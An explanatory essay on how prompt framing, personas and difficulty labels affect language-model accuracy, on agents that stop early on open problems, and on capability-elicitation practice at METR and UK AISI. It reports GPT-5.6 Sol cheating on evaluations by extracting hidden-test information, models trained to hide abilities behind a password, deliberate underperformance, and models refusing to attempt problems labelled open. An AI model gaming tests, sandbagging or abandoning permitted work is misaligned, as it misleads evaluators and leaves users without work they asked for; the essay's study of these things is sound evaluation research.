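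Some of the rankings have little to do with expected ability. On TruthfulQA, a model playing a fascist may endorse false claims because it associates them with the role. On MMLU, models scored higher when playing more educated roles, as one would expect if they were imitating those people's knowledge. They also scored higher when playing men or women than when playing transgender or nonbinary people, which is harder to explain that way.

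The results of *Bias Runs Deep* and Luz de Araujo and Roth's study differ most sharply for the atheist role. In *Bias Runs Deep*, it did significantly worse than "a human" on at least 83% of the datasets. In Luz de Araujo and Roth's study, "person of atheism belief" had GPT-3.5's best average score of all 162 roles. The studies used different versions of the model, different questions and different baselines, so the results don't strictly contradict each other. But they make it doubtful that a fixed association between atheists and low ability caused the lower scores in *Bias Runs Deep*. The instruction to stay strictly in character may have lowered scores more than the identity did.

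Luz de Araujo and Roth also report very different refusal rates for roles that mean the same thing, such as "gay person" and "homosexual person".

### Are they the same effect?

Steele and Aronson describe stereotype threat as a threat to the self. A student who cares about doing well in a subject belongs to a group with a bad reputation in it, and failing would seem to confirm that reputation. A model gets its group identity from the prompt, one sentence before the question. None of these experiments shows that the model has a stake in the group's reputation, and their results can be explained without assuming it does.

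Black students who expected a test of ability distanced themselves from the stereotype. They reported liking basketball and rap music less, and most wouldn't state their race. People under stereotype threat are thought to fail while trying to disprove the stereotype. ChatGPT-3.5 instead failed by acting it out, giving the stereotype as the reason for not answering.

The proposed causes also differ. In people, worry is thought to use up attention and working memory, so scores should fall most on hard tests and under time pressure. Giving a model a role changes which text it is likely to produce, including whether it produces an answer at all. A model could in principle show something similar to the human process if a role led it to fill its reasoning with doubts about its ability and it reached its output limit before solving the problem. The doubts would then appear in the reasoning, and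 a higher limit would reduce the loss. Neither *Bias Runs Deep* nor Luz de Araujo and Roth's study reports this pattern.

Gupta and colleagues tried to remove the bias by telling the model not to refuse, not to make stereotypical assumptions, or to treat the role as equal to any human, but these instructions had little or no effect. Changing "a physically disabled person" to "a physically disabled historian" for history questions, or to a lawyer for legal ones, reduced the loss considerably. This result helps to distinguish stereotype threat from imitation. Stereotype threat should be strongest in people who care about the subject, so a disabled historian should be at least as vulnerable as anyone else. If the model is instead imitating a kind of person, it should do better on history questions in the historian role, since historians know the subject.

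Siddique, Turner and Espinosa-Anke (2024), in *Who is better at math, Jenny or Jingzhen?*, give independent evidence that models have learned the stereotypes needed for such imitation. They measured the probability that models assigned to sentences linking 40 combinations of gender and ethnicity to various descriptions, then had the models write character profiles from names alone. The models linked the same groups to the same stereotypes in both tests. Larger models wrote more stereotypical profiles, even when told not to.

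That last finding is compatible with GPT-4's small gap between roles, because describing a character and answering a question are different tasks. A model can write a stereotypical profile of Jenny and still give the right answer when told to be her. Newer models often answer too well for the role they are playing, as the studies of simulated children found.

Imitation of stereotypes doesn't explain all of these results. There is no familiar stereotype that physically disabled people can't understand law, and the model's statement that it couldn't "physically perform" research looks more like an overly literal reading of "disabled". ChatGPT-3.5 also showed no overall loss when given the identity of a woman, despite the familiar stereotype about women and mathematics. Developers may have trained the model most thoroughly against the best-known stereotypes, or the average over 24 datasets may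 hide a loss in mathematics.

### What the analogy is good for

The research on people is still a useful source of experiments. A close counterpart to Steele and Aronson's first study would use a stereotype about language models, for example that they are bad at arithmetic. One prompt would describe hard problems as a test of whether language models can really do arithmetic, and the other would describe the same problems as examples of different methods. Both would state the same level of difficulty, and neither would tell the model to play a role. To count as the same effect, a drop in accuracy under the first prompt would have to appear mainly on hard problems, remain when refusals are excluded, and be absent in a subject where models have no bad reputation.

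Even a positive result would show only that the scores follow a similar pattern, because a model could produce that pattern by imitation. Models learn from text that includes a large literature on stereotype threat. Schreier counts about 23,000 search results for the term, and much of the early work reports that women do worse in mathematics when reminded of the stereotype. A model playing a woman in such an experiment could reproduce the published result, even though the 822 women in the replications did not.

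The human experiment closest to assigning a model an identity has a similar history. Shih, Pittinsky and Ambady (1999) reported that Asian women's mathematics scores depended on which identity the researchers had brought to mind. *A Secondary Replication Attempt of Stereotype Susceptibility*, a preregistered study, found that reminding Asian women of these identities made no difference to their scores. A model whose score changed with its assigned identity would be a poor simulation of the women in the replication, and human psychology would do little to explain the change.

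## Telling a model that a task is easy, hard or unsolved

A prompt can also set an expectation by describing the task, as in "this is easy", "this is an olympiad problem" or "nobody has solved this". Such a description could matter most for reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer, because it could change how long they work and when they give up.

Some of these labels also carry information about the problem. "This is an olympiad problem" implies that a short solution exists and needs only school-level methods. "Nobody has solved this" implies that the obvious methods have probably failed. "This is easy" and "this is hard" come closest to a pure expectation frame.

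### Direct tests of a label

Experiments that change only a difficulty label and report both accuracy and reasoning length seem to be very rare. The closest is a preliminary test by Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) in *Think How to Think*. They began a reasoning model's answer with either "This is a simple question, let's think quickly" or "It seems difficult, let's think thoroughly", and let the model continue. The opening sometimes matched the problem's real difficulty and sometimes contradicted it. These openings shortened the reasoning much more than a reminder in the prompt did, especially when they matched the difficulty.

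Each opening also contains an instruction to think quickly or thoroughly, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the label. The words appear as the model's own, whereas a user's label would be in the prompt. Liu and colleagues report the comparison only as a chart.

They give full figures for the reminder, which was worded roughly as "Please think quickly if you find it easy". Across three models and five benchmarks, it changed the average length of reasoning by between −14.3% and +5.1%. Accuracy fell in nine of the 15 comparisons and rose in two, but most of the changes were small. On AIME 2024, which has 30 questions, each of the two falls was a single question. The reminder leaves the model to judge the difficulty, so these results don't show the effect of telling a model that a task is easy.

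Researchers could test the effect of stated difficulty directly and with few resources. They could put "This problem is easy", "This problem is hard" or a control such as "This problem is algebra" before the same questions, then compare accuracy, response length and the share of runs that hit the output limit for each question.

### How a label could change when a model stops

A label such as "hard" could lengthen a model's reasoning by suggesting that the problem needs more work, or shorten it by suggesting that no amount of work will be enough. "Unsolved" seems more likely to shorten it.

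An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a solver starts by giving a problem a 50% chance of being within reach, and each hour spent on a problem within reach has a 20% chance of producing a solution. The first hour then has a 10% chance of success. Every fruitless hour makes it less likely that the problem is within reach:

**r′ = r(1 − q) / (1 − rq)**

Here r is the chance that the problem is within reach before the hour, r′ is the chance after it, and q is the hourly chance of solving a problem that is within reach. A solver that stops once the next hour's chance of success, rq, drops below 5% works for five hours. If the label "unsolved" lowers the starting value of r to 20%, rq is only 4% in the first hour, so the solver never begins. When the problem is in fact within reach, a solver with the same ability but without the label finds a solution 67% of the time.

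A model could learn to respond the same way from its training text, without any such calculation. In that text, the phrase "open problem" is probably followed by a survey of partial results much more often than by a proof.

### Reasoning length and perceived difficulty

Reasoning models write more on harder problems, up to a point. For questions within a model's ability, *CoDiQ* (2026) finds correlations of 0.83 and 0.85 between the number of tokens the model uses and two measures of difficulty. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) reports that six models, like people, reasoned longer about harder content-moderation dilemmas. The researchers set the difficulty in advance and kept the inputs similar in length, so longer questions don't explain the result. But they changed the dilemma itself, so the models could work out the difficulty without being told.

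The link between difficulty and answer length weakens on hard questions. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) compares two models and finds that a model's answers are sometimes shorter on questions both models find hard than on easier questions, which only the other model finds hard.

A model's own remarks about difficulty also have little to do with how much it then writes. *Exploring the System 1 Thinking Capability of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) notes that models sometimes open with a remark such as "This looks like a simple problem". After such a remark, all but one of the models still wrote about as much as usual. The remark is similar to a prompt that says "this is easy", except that the model supplies the label itself.

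Models may also be poor at judging difficulty when asked. In Liu and colleagues' tests, a 7-billion-parameter model classified problems correctly only 10–20% of the time, but it mostly chose "medium", and the answer key contained only "easy" and "hard". With "medium" removed, it still failed to tell the two apart. In *Learning When to Think* (2025), a prompt made a model skip its reasoning on some questions. Across 500 competition problems sorted into eight levels of difficulty, the model skipped its reasoning about as often at every level.

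Some developers provide a setting for how much effort a model should put into reasoning, but even this may have little effect. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) finds that raising it from low to high barely changed the length of reasoning on arithmetic in both models tested and had only a modest effect on logic problems. The paper interprets the setting as an upper limit on length. Wording can have a large effect when it prescribes extra work, as Weinberger and Hozez's request for several approaches did. Simply labeling a task would probably have much less effect.

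### Internal signals

A model's internal activity contains more information about difficulty than its behaviour suggests. *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) trained a simple probe to read a problem's difficulty from the model's state at the end of the question. It traced the signal to particular attention heads, the components that carry information between parts of a text. The signal did not always agree with entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about its next word. *Exploring the System 1 Thinking Capability of Large Reasoning Models* also found that internal activity changes steadily with difficulty, even though the models' remarks about easy questions didn't shorten their answers.

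A difficulty label in the prompt would therefore compete with the model's own estimate from the problem itself. It would be informative to attach false labels to problems and check whether they change the probe's reading or only the length of the answer.

Two further papers, *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) and *More Capable, Less Faithful* (2026), study how models handle mathematical problems that may have no solution. In both, a second model records whether the solver ultimately treated the problem as solvable, and an incorrect or incomplete attempt still counts as "solvable". This marking rule would be useful for testing labels such as "hard" or "unsolved" because it separates giving up from getting the answer wrong.

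Some researchers call a problem "unsolvable" if, for example, it contradicts itself or leaves out necessary information. Others use the word for problems that are too hard for a particular model. A problem that nobody has solved yet may not be unsolvable in either sense, but a model told that it is "unsolved" could respond as if it were.

### Agents that stop early

The clearest evidence that models give up too soon comes from Yao, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *OpenFrontiers*. They tested seven agents (models that use tools in a loop) on 50 research problems in mathematics. Forty had been solved in 2026 and ten were still open. The agents had three hours per problem and had to write their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

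In one version of the experiment, an attempt ended when the agent stopped. In the other, the researchers resumed the session with a message giving the remaining time, the state of the submission and some concrete suggestions. The table shows the results for attempts without internet access.

| Agent | Median time before stopping, minutes | Solved out of 40, agent decides when to stop | Solved out of 40, session resumed |
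|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-6-luna | 1.7 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 3.1 | 2 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 22.2 | 3 | 3 |
| Kimi-K3 | 30.3 | 2 | 3 |
| GLM-5.3 | 90.0 | 2 | 0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 180.1 | 0 | 0 |

The three agents that stopped earliest gained most from being resumed. When allowed to stop freely, Claude Sonnet 5.5 left a proof file in only 3 of its 50 attempts and GPT-6-luna left none. Both scored zero, almost entirely because they left no proof to grade, so reporting only those scores would have underestimated both models.

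However, the individual gains are small. GLM-5.3 went from two solved problems to none, which couldn't happen if the resumed sessions simply continued the earlier attempts. The two columns must come from separate runs, so some of the differences are chance. GPT-6.1-sol's result of five extra solutions and no losses would happen by luck about 6% of the time. But the three models that stopped early gained 11 solutions together, which is hard to explain by luck alone. The message also gave them more working time and practical suggestions, so the gain doesn't show the effect of changing expectations alone.

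Resuming a session didn't always lead to more work. Most of Claude Sonnet 5.5's resumed attempts ended because it went 20 straight rounds without using a tool, repeating that no progress was possible. Its median time rose only from 0.3 to 5.1 minutes. The two GPT agents usually worked for the full three hours.

### Puzzles that models don't abandon

Guan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, report the opposite problem. They gave five models puzzles that require combining three to eight numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. When the prompt didn't invite the models to decline, they almost never did, even when they got most of the puzzles wrong. When the prompt encouraged them to admit that they couldn't solve a puzzle, they still made more than 80% of the futile attempts on the hardest puzzles, and one model, gpt-oss-120b, never declined.

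Most of the failures looked like solutions but contained an error, such as a wrong sum or a number used twice. In the invited condition, a futile attempt by Qwen3-32B was two to three times as long as a refusal. As the puzzles got harder, this model became less likely to decline the ones it couldn't solve and began to decline some that it could.

Guan and colleagues call a puzzle unsolvable for a model if the model gets it right in no more than half its attempts. A puzzle with a 40% chance of success therefore counts as unsolvable, but giving up on it would be a mistake under right-or-wrong marking. In their opening example, DeepSeek-R1 failed to make 0.3 from 1, 5, 6, 8 and 9, although (5 + 6 − 8) / (1 + 9) = 0.3. They suggest that it should have replied that it couldn't reach 0.3 with those numbers, which would have meant giving up on a solvable puzzle.

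### Why some models quit and others persist

Task length, instructions and the "open problem" label could each explain why agents gave up on research problems while models persisted with number puzzles. But all three were the same for the seven agents in *OpenFrontiers*, and the median time they spent still ranged from about 20 seconds to the full three hours. Most of that variation must come from the models and the software that runs them. Software can't be the whole explanation, because the agents at the two extremes, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Qwen3.8-27B, both ran in Claude Code.

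The choice of models may also explain much of the conflict between the two papers. Guan and colleagues tested only open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. In *OpenFrontiers*, the open-weight models were the ones that kept working, and the most persistent was a newer relative of the Qwen models that had not given up on number puzzles.

The tasks probably matter too. A number puzzle calls for one short answer, and a model can finish by writing something that looks right. Lean rejects false proofs, so an agent working in it can't finish that way, but it can end a session by reporting that it found nothing. Neither paper varies these features separately.

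In *OpenFrontiers*, Yao and colleagues removed lines that revealed a problem's status, so the label itself did not directly cause agents to stop. A model could still recognize a famous conjecture from its statement. An agent might also stop because its context window, the limited amount of text a model can work with at once, is nearly full, but that can't explain attempts that end within 20 seconds.

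### When a model recognizes an open problem

Several mathematicians and AI researchers have seen models hold back because a problem was open. *Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs* (Wang, 2026) describes work on a question from 2012 about whether the internal weights of AdaBoost, which combines many weak predictors into a strong one, always settle into a repeating cycle. Claude Opus 4.6 regularly refused to try because it recognized the problem as open, and every model in the project did this at times.

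Telling the models to keep pushing for a complete solution didn't lead to real progress. Then Claude Opus 4.6, acting as critic, set out two specific routes, and GPT-5.4 Pro was explicitly told to pursue a disproof. GPT-5.4 Pro then produced the core of a counterexample, so the answer to the question is no. The new direction helped where encouragement had not, but this was one project without a controlled comparison.

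In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) changed their prompt for a similar reason. They gave GPT models 200 randomly chosen conjectures from recent mathematics papers. In the first round, some answers seemed to be mainly literature reviews rather than attempts to solve the problem, and the models made a median of 18 web search calls per attempt. For later rounds, they turned off web search and told the model not to "infer that it is unsolvable because it is labeled open".

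The first round produced a proof or counterexample for 82 conjectures. The second produced one for 26 of the remaining 118, and the third for 17 of the 92 still left. The median output also grew by 38% between the first and second rounds. The later results can't be credited to the new wording, because the later rounds also used stronger models and passed on the notes from earlier attempts. The first prompt also described "unresolved" as an acceptable outcome and a flawed proof as far worse, which directly encouraged the models to abstain.

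*h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that writes proofs in Lean and has a similar warning in its prompt. The prompt tells the model to keep a problem's reputation as open or hard out of its reasoning, and mentions George Dantzig. As a student, Dantzig arrived late to a statistics class, mistook two unsolved problems on the board for homework and solved them. His is the best-known case of a person solving a problem without being told it was unsolved, but nobody knows whether he would have failed if he had been told. The agent settled eight problems that a public collection listed as open, but it also received constant feedback from Lean and could work for many hours, so these results don't isolate the effect of the warning either.

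OpenAI used comparable instructions when GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a 1970s claim about covering a network with loops. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* reports that the prompt told the model not to dismiss the problem as unsolved, to use up to 64 agents in parallel and to spend at least eight hours before giving up. These instructions concern time and method, not praise, although the article sums them up as telling the model "to believe in itself". The mathematician Andrew Sutherland describes most of the prompt as scaffolding to make the model put in the effort.

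None of these cases compares the same model on the same problem with and without being told that the problem is open. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Solved and Unsolved Problems in Graph Theory* (2026) compares a model's work on a solved problem with its work on a different, open one. On the open problem, the model described partial progress and suggested smaller problems to work on, which could have been a response to the problem's status or to its difficulty.

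Hiding the label would be difficult because a model may recognize the problem anyway. A better experiment would use obscure conjectures or newly written problems that a model is unlikely to have seen. It would describe each one as a textbook exercise in one condition and as an open problem in the other, and keep the time limit, tools and permission to give up the same.

### What "unsolved" reveals about difficulty

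The fact that a problem is open is a weak reason for a model to give up on it. *OpenFrontiers* lists 110 mathematical questions that were still open at the start of 2026 and have since been resolved. For 55 of them, the published material credits an AI system with the key mathematics. Some of these solutions took little prompting. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved a problem posed by Paul Erdős from a single prompt.

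Sutherland suggests that a problem's reputation for difficulty can sustain itself, because experts and students spend less time on problems they believe are hard. Other problems stay listed as open by mistake, after they have been solved. Quanta Magazine reports that 111 of Erdős's problems changed from "open" to "solved" on a website between the start of 2024 and August 2025, and that some had been solved years earlier.

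A conjecture may also be open only because its author stated it carelessly. Some of the counterexamples found by Jenne and colleagues' models were as simple as a network with a single point, which the author had probably meant to exclude. Moalla and colleagues' agent produced a short disproof of the collection's version of the Poincaré conjecture, a famous theorem, because that version lacked a necessary condition.

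Success rates on open problems vary widely from list to list. Moalla and colleagues' agent settled 8 of 236, or about 3%. The newest models in *OEIS Open* (2026), which uses conjectures about number sequences, resolved 43–44% of a random subset, though the selection left out famous problems. Jenne and colleagues' model produced proofs or counterexamples for about 105 of the 200 conjectures. These passed a check by another copy of the model, but experts did not review them. Someone who knew only that a problem was on a list of open problems could therefore reasonably estimate a model's chance of solving it at anywhere from a few percent to about half.

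## Finding the most a model can do

A problem's reputation is a poor guide to whether a model can solve it, so evaluators have to let the model try. They learn much more from a success than from a failure. If a model writes a proof and a computer accepts it, the model can prove the theorem, whatever the prompt implied about its chances. A failed attempt doesn't show that the model lacks the ability, because a different prompt, a longer run or a better tool might still have worked.

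### Lower bounds and failed prompts

Let A(e) be a model's true accuracy on some kind of question under method e, where a method is any permitted combination of wording, reasoning effort, tools and further training. The capability ceiling is the highest accuracy that any of these methods can produce:

**C = max A(e), over all permitted methods e**

No A(e) can exceed C, so the score under any one method is a lower bound on C. C may still be high when that score is low, because another method may do better.

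A model's measured score is slightly too high to use as a lower bound on its capability. A model that gets 147 of 198 GPQA Diamond questions right scores 74%, but sampling error means we can be 95% confident only that its accuracy is above about 69%. Guessing also inflates scores. If a model knows the answers to a share k of four-option questions and guesses the rest at random, its expected score is k + (1 − k)/4, so a score of 70% could mean it knows 60% of the answers.

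Failures rule out much less. Suppose a tester draws prompts at random from a large pool of sensible ones and tries each on the same problem. After one failure, the tester can't rule out, at the usual 95% confidence level, that up to 95% of the pool would work. After ten failures in a row, up to 26% might still work, and after sixty, up to 5%. Even sixty failures don't show whether methods outside the pool would work. If none of the prompts gives the model a calculator, they could all fail on a sum that the model could do with a calculator.

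### When a gain under a frame counts

The reason a frame worked often doesn't matter for a lower bound on capability. If praise raises accuracy by three points on new questions, the bound goes up by three points, even if a control sentence raises accuracy just as much. The control shows that the expectation didn't cause the gain, but the model can still reach the higher score.

The gain has to hold on questions that the tester didn't use to choose the frame, and it has to come from the model. "You are an expert in modular arithmetic" names the method, so whoever picked that role for the question solved part of it. METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, gives a workable rule in its elicitation guidelines (METR, 2024). Testers may add facts that help on every task, such as the current date, how the tools work or what language models are generally good at. If a model needs a hint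 for one particular task, METR counts that as a real limitation. A general description of what language models can do is close to an expectation frame, except that it has to be accurate. A sentence that the tester chooses before seeing any of the questions can't leak their answers.

A frame can also raise a score just by making the model decline fewer questions. Testers can check for this by running the prompts again without an option to decline.

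In tests of agents, a higher score may come from cheating. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same simple agent program. In some attempts, the model used its intermediate submissions to extract information about hidden tests. METR measures a task's length by how long a human expert needs to complete it, and reports a model's time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours when it discarded them, and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

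METR also believes that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats. A frame such as "failure is not an option" might therefore raise a score only because it makes the model more likely to cheat.

### Typical, average and best performance

Evaluators can report three numbers for the same model. Typical performance is its accuracy with the prompt and settings that people actually use, so it indicates what to expect in practice. The average over reasonable prompts is useful for comparing models because it depends less on whether a particular wording suits one of them. To measure best performance after selection, evaluators take the method that did best in earlier trials and test its accuracy on new questions. The result shows what a determined user could get from the model, and it is the closest of the three to the most the model can do.

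Suppose a company's product uses a wording under which a model's true accuracy is 66%, and five other reasonable wordings would give 69%, 70%, 70%, 71% and 74%. The model's typical performance is 66%, its average across the six wordings is 70% and its best is 74%. A tester who compares the wordings on only a few questions might pick the 71% wording by mistake. The result on new questions would still be a valid lower bound on the most the model can do, but the 74% wording would give a higher one.

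*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. It recommends scoring every model's output in the same way, but allows different prompts for different models when the aim is to find out what each can do.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, limits each run to 2.5 million tokens when it measures time horizons on hacking tasks, to keep results comparable. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports that without the cap, AISI found success rates too high to calculate a time horizon. AISI reports that even with the cap, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the longest tasks. The capped results can be used to compare models, but they are not estimates of the most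 these models can do.

Pass@k counts a task as solved if any of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt has a one-in-three chance of success, three independent attempts will include a success 70% of the time. Pass@k is a fair measure of capability when something, such as a proof checker, can identify the correct attempt. Five random guesses at a four-option question include the right answer 76% of the time, but a user without the answer key wouldn't know which guess was correct.

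Each of these numbers can also describe performance either on the benchmark's own questions or on similar questions outside it. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, separates the two in its February 2026 statistical guidance. A claim about a general ability such as scientific reasoning covers both, so it is more uncertain than a claim about the benchmark alone.

### What METR and AISI do in practice

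METR's guidelines divide failures into three kinds. Spurious failures have a simple fix that would work on almost any task. Real failures have no obvious fix. Tradeoffs are failures that testers can fix for one task at the risk of causing problems on others.

Many of the spurious failures resemble the effects of a discouraging frame. METR's examples include a model that wrongly states that it can't use the internet, one that gives up with plenty of its token budget left, and one that assumes a task must contain a mistake because it seems too hard. Testers may correct such a failure and rerun the task, or count the run as a success. If they count it as a success, the result is an estimate of what the model could do with a little more work rather than a demonstrated lower bound. METR described the guidelines as informed guesses and had not yet used them in a full evaluation.

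Under the guidelines, testers should also use at least basic fine-tuning (further training on examples), the best available tools and the strongest scaffold (the program that connects a model to its tools and runs it in a loop). METR's more recent account of its own tests, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, doesn't mention fine-tuning. Staff try the model on a small development set, choose a scaffold and fix spurious failures. They then run each task in a separate test set six times, check whether the model had enough tokens, and have several people review any runs that look like cheating.

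For the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, OpenAI supplied a "railfree" version of the model, presumably one with fewer safeguards, and a guide to setting up OpenAI's own scaffold. Outside testers depend on developers for this kind of access, and rewording prompts cannot fully replace it.

UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, published in July 2025, calls for a baseline, a pilot study, and precautions against test questions leaking into the material used for tuning. Researchers also report negative results so that colleagues don't repeat failed ideas. AISI's examples of useful prompts encourage strategic thinking or breaking a task into parts. These are instructions rather than praise, as are the wording changes the International Network suggests, such as making the task clearer or changing the format.

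The Network builds on *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, draft guidance from the American agency NIST. It recommends dividing the questions into three separate sets: two to five questions for exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the reported result. It also recommends documenting every prompt change and reporting the level of reasoning effort.

That division would work badly for testing expectation frames on GPQA Diamond because it would leave only 40 to 59 questions for the reported result. The standard error would be 6 to 7 points, larger than most framing effects. The Network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute size of the tuning set usually matters more. A tester choosing among a few sentences needs less data for tuning and more for the final measurement.

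Both organisations have trouble finding tests that are hard enough. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that capabilities were also getting harder to measure. When a model solves almost everything in a test, the lower bound on its ability is close to the top of the scale, and the test can't show how much more the model can do.

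### A fixed budget: FrontierMath Erdős

In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) tested five models on 68 conjectures that Paul Erdős had posed or popularised and that were still open in August 2026. Bloom, a mathematician who runs a website about Erdős's problems, picked them for their interest and difficulty. A model had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with one attempt, $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time. All five models used the same agent program, which is public, so anyone can check the prompts it gives them.

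GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures (3%). Two earlier OpenAI models (GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) and two from Anthropic (Claude Fable 5 and 5.1) resolved none. A score of 0 out of 68 is compatible with an average success rate of up to 4.3% per attempt, which is higher than GPT-6 Astra's score, so these four models may still be able to solve some of the problems. A model may also find a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean.

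Adamczewski and Bloom then gave GPT-6 Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and some changes to the agent. In all, it resolved five of the 68 conjectures. It solved two of the additional ones in only one of three attempts each, so a tester who had stopped after one failure could easily have concluded that the model couldn't solve them. Finding all five solutions cost over $220,000 in computing, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run. Adamczewski and Bloom distinguish this result from the benchmark's 3%, which measures how the model does in one attempt at a set price. The five solutions were the most that anyone had got from it on these problems.

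The further attempts also included 172 at 56 of the unsolved conjectures, and all 172 failed. This is better evidence of difficulty than one failure per conjecture, but it is only about three attempts each. After three failures, the chance of success on a given conjecture could still be as high as 63% per attempt.

Even a fixed budget can be miscalculated. OpenAI hadn't announced GPT-6 Astra's prices, so the researchers charged its work at GPT-5.6 Sol's rates, which turned out to be about half as much. They corrected the score by excluding a disproof that had actually cost $405, but they couldn't correct how the model had paced its work. When it had actually spent its $300 budget, the budget tool showed about $140 remaining, and the researchers acknowledge that it might have behaved differently with the true figure.

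The agent could delegate work to copies of itself, keep notes, and search an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers. In *OEIS Open*, neither the richer agent nor the collection had improved accuracy over a basic agent with few tools. Adamczewski and Bloom included both anyway, because later models may make better use of them.

### Frames compared with budgets, tools and training

The effects of praise and expert roles look small beside the largest effects of a bigger token budget.

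| Change | Test | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraging sentence | Eight BIG-Bench Hard tasks, GPT-3.5 | About 2 points |
| Role that matches the subject instead of a mismatched one | MMLU, open models | 0.4 points |
| 1 million to 10 million tokens | Software tasks | About 25% |
| Budget raised to 5 million tokens | Humanity's Last Exam and similar questions | About 22% |
| 10 million to 100 million tokens | Simulated cyberattacks | Up to 59% |
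| 8 million to 32 million tokens | METR's software tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 | Almost none |
| Developer's own scaffold instead of METR's | METR's software tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 | No significant difference |

The 25% and 22% figures come from AISI research described by The Decoder. If they are relative increases, a model that solves 40% of the software tasks with one million tokens would solve about 50% with ten million. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* provides the 59% figure and finds that performance rises roughly with the logarithm of the budget, with no sign of a plateau. Each tenfold increase in the budget therefore adds about the same amount.

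Larger budgets help most when the old limit was cutting attempts short. UK AISI describes a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens, so a test with a lower limit would have made capable models look unable to do it. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* therefore recommends large budgets for testing the hacking skills of recent models. In METR's test of Claude Opus 4.5, however, quadrupling the budget barely changed the result, perhaps because few attempts had been running out of tokens.

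In the same test, METR (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, the developers' own coding programs, and compared the results with those from its own general scaffolds, which it hadn't optimised for either developer's models. When METR resampled the data many times, Claude Code did better in 50.7% of the samples, about what chance would produce, and Codex did better in 14.5%. METR suggests that prompts encouraging the agents not to give up early might have helped moderately. Such wording is the most likely to matter for agents, since a model that stops after 20 seconds gets no benefit from a larger budget.

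METR's time horizons are too imprecise to detect an ordinary framing effect. METR (2026) notes that the error bars have usually been about a factor of two in each direction, and that it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% better than the previous best. If a sentence of praise lengthened a model's time horizon by 10%, the measurement would not show it.

Formatting has sometimes had a larger effect than any of these changes. Apollo Research cites a 2023 study in which small changes to prompt layout changed the accuracy of open models by up to 76 points. Those models are old, but a tester should still settle on an answer format before spending time on frames.

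The effect of further training is harder to summarise in one number. AISI cites research in which elicitation techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have, but its list of techniques covers prompts, tools and scaffolds. *The Elicitation Game* (2025) tested the effect more directly, using models trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password and then trying to recover the ability without it. Prompting worked on multiple-choice questions, but on a programming task only fine-tuning recovered the ability in the most resistant models. METR similarly suggests running an evaluation on a password-locked model to see whether the procedure reveals the hidden ability. Changing the frame also cannot rule out that a model is underperforming deliberately.

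These comparisons use different models and tests, so they give only a rough ranking. A tenfold budget can also cost ten times as much, while a sentence of praise adds a few tokens. Trying a few frames is therefore reasonable even if the expected gain is small, as long as the tester also puts effort into other elicitation methods.

### A test procedure

The following procedure measures the effect of expectation frames and uses any gain to raise the lower bound. The numbers are for a benchmark of 1,200 multiple-choice science questions.

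1. **Write the plan first.** State the permitted tools, the marking rule, the main comparison and which of the three kinds of performance the test will report. Carro, Burnell and colleagues, in *PREP-Eval*, provide a protocol for registering such plans in advance.
2. **Fix the prompts.** Use a neutral prompt, three frames ("You are excellent at science", "You are bad at science" and "This question is very hard") and a control sentence ("This question is about science"). Nobody should adapt them to individual questions.
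3. **Check the set-up on a few spare questions.** Read the full replies, and correct any faults in the format or the marking program for all five prompts alike.
4. **Make two versions of each prompt.** One requires an answer, and the other allows "I don't know" and states how many points a wrong answer loses.
5. **Give every prompt the same budget.** Keep the reasoning effort, tools and token limit constant, and record how many runs reach the limit. If many do, raise it for all the prompts.
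6. **Repeat every question five times.** This makes 60,000 answers. Run the prompts in random order, so that a change in the provider's service during the test doesn't affect only one of them.
7. **Choose on one set and report on another.** Use 300 questions to choose the best prompt and the other 900 to measure it. With 900 questions, a paired comparison has a good chance of detecting a three-point effect.
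8. **Read the surprising replies.** Look for refusals, unfinished work, cheating and correct answers that the program marked wrong.

A shared token limit is fair for comparing prompts on one model, but it can restrict one model much more than another. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 got the same overall score at their highest effort settings, but GPT-6 Astra used 27,000 output tokens per task and Claude Fable 5.1 used 78,000. A limit of 30,000 tokens would have cut off many of Claude Fable 5.1's attempts.

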